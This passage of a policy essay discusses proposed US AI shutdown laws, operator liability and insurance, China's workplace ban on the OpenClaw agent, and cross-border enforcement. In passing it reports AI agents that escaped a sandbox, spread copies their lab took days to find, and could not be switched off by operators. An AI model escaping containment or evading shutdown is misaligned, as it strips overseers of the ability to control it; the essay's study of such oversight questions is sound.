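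There is good evidence for this argument. OpenAI needed days to find every copy of its own agents, and a legal duty backed by inspections might have exposed that weakness before an emergency did. Clark's support is more credible because his company, Anthropic, would have to pay for the switch, although Anthropic already mostly meets the requirement, which could also burden its competitors more. His case applies to systems that labs run themselves. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that switching off software on a local device requires remote access to it and a user who doesn't disable the mechanism, but an operator in arrangement D can refuse that access and disable the mechanism.

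In their October essay *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bills settle who would give the order, but each names a different member of the cabinet, so Congress would have to choose or risk conflicting orders. The second question is serious for everybody who depends on a model, because an order to stop inference could switch off a hospital's scheduling assistant along with a criminal's agent. The third is most serious for the Kill Switch Act, because its definition of lost control is so easy to meet. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about when officials may act, but they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster with almost no experience to guide them.

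Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, doubts that officials could use such a power in time to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. The July timeline supports his first point, since no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that OpenAI hadn't noticed. But that point doesn't weaken the case for requiring companies to maintain a working switch, which would save time no matter who decided to use it. His second point depends on how much companies would do without a law, and what they did in July was not enough.

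Gary McGraw, who heads a research institute on machine learning security, wants regulators to require companies to disclose how they train and test their models instead of dictating what they may build. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a badly engineered sandbox. Disclosure might help outsiders find such faults earlier, but it can't stop an agent that has already escaped.

### Where the bills stand

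Neither bill appears to have left committee by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in January. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Either bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

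The FRONTIER Act may come back in a different form. The July version would prevent states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would threaten the California, New York and Illinois laws. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. Under the new bill, state attorneys general could enforce many of the reporting and audit duties but would have no part in emergency orders. The blogger Zvi therefore overstated the problem in *AI #179 Part 2* when he worried that enforcement would depend on one appointed official and that nobody else could act if that person lost interest.

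On 19 November Trahan published an outline of legislation that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The new text had not appeared a week later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and his June executive order on AI security explicitly avoided mandatory licensing. Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

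### Making operators pay

Rules on operators could cover agents that no developer can reach. The FRONTIER Act would leave such rules to the states, which could still regulate people who use AI as long as they imposed no new duties on how developers build and release models.

The simplest rule is that people answer for what their agents do. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity took a compatible view, treating the shopping agent as a tool and the customer as the one using Amazon's site. Under either approach, an operator can't easily blame the software, but one that took reasonable care might still owe nothing if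 its agent followed a new kind of hidden instruction.

The EU has concentrated on manufacturers. From 9 December 2026, its new product liability rules treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries or damaged property without proving negligence. The rules exclude free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and they don't cover purely financial losses. If an agent cheated a shop out of a thousand euros, the shop would have to rely on ordinary national law and find the person responsible.

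Liability deters operators only if victims can find them and they can pay. Let p be the chance that a victim identifies the operator and wins, L the loss, and W the amount the operator can pay. On average the operator pays

p × min(L, W)

for each such loss. Suppose an agent causes a loss of $1 million, its operator has $50,000, and victims succeed in one case out of five. The operator can expect to pay

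0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000,

which is 1% of the harm. If victims succeeded every time, the figure would rise only to 5%. Better identification alone therefore doesn't solve the problem for small operators. A bank has the opposite position, since it can pay and is easy to find, so liability gives it a strong reason to control its agents.

Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available for compensation, as it does for cars. As a hypothetical example, if one insured agent in 10,000 caused a $1 million loss each year, the average annual cost would be $100 per agent, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer could also require a spending cap, a sandbox or stored logs, and refuse customers who wouldn't use them. But insurers have little history from which to estimate how often agents cause losses, or whether one flaw might make thousands of them fail on the same day. A government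 would also need a way to notice uninsured agents, which have no equivalent of a car's number plate. Criminals wouldn't buy cover, and insurers normally refuse to pay for deliberate crimes.

If an agent's operator has died or disappeared, a victim might still claim against the dead person's estate or a company's remaining assets, but the threat of liability cannot persuade anyone to shut the agent down.

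### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

A government can also forbid certain people to use an agent. In March 2026, China banned the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-run companies, and bank employees had to declare existing installations.

These restrictions work without the cooperation of OpenClaw's developers or any model provider, whether the agent runs on a hosted model or a downloaded one. Employers can search their own networks, close accounts and discipline staff who disobey. The restrictions should therefore reach even arrangement D when the machine is in the office, which no order to a developer can do. They also disrupt relatively little, because they affect only workplaces where a leak or a mistaken payment could be especially serious.

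The same features also limit the restrictions. Three Chinese companies still hosted about half of the exposed instances that CyberDesserts found at the end of March. Without a comparable count from before the restrictions, this is weak evidence of how well employers complied, but it suggests that many private operators kept running the program. A rule that names one program also leaves room for dispute over whether it covers variants such as KimiClaw and AutoClaw. Employees who installed an agent secretly have a reason not to declare it.

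Two members of the US House have proposed something similar for models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The Act could remove an agent based on GLM-5.2 from a federal laptop, but private companies could still run the same agent.

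### Operators and orders across borders

An order to a model provider can easily affect customers in other countries. When Washington acted against Fable 5 in June, customers in Britain lost access too, without any decision by a British court or minister. Regulating providers therefore gives the country where they are based effective control, but it worries everyone else. Mondaq notes that Britain has export-control powers that could cover AI, though their main purpose is to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. They would be of little use to a British minister who wanted to stop an American lab's agent.

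A country usually can't enforce its rules on operators abroad by itself. If someone in another country uses an open-weight model to defraud the Dublin firm, Irish police need that country's help to identify the operator, search the premises and seize the machine. A court judgment for damages is worth little if the operator has no property within the court's reach. Some governments will help, especially if the agent has also harmed their own citizens, but legal requests often take months, which is too slow to stop an agent that can empty an account in minutes.

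The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that supply the European market and, in some cases, foreign operators whose systems produce results for use in the EU. The Commission can put real pressure on a developer that earns money in Europe, but an anonymous operator abroad who sells nothing there has no turnover to fine. In practice, European authorities would have to ask the operator's own government to act or find a host, bank or platform within their reach that could cut the agent off.
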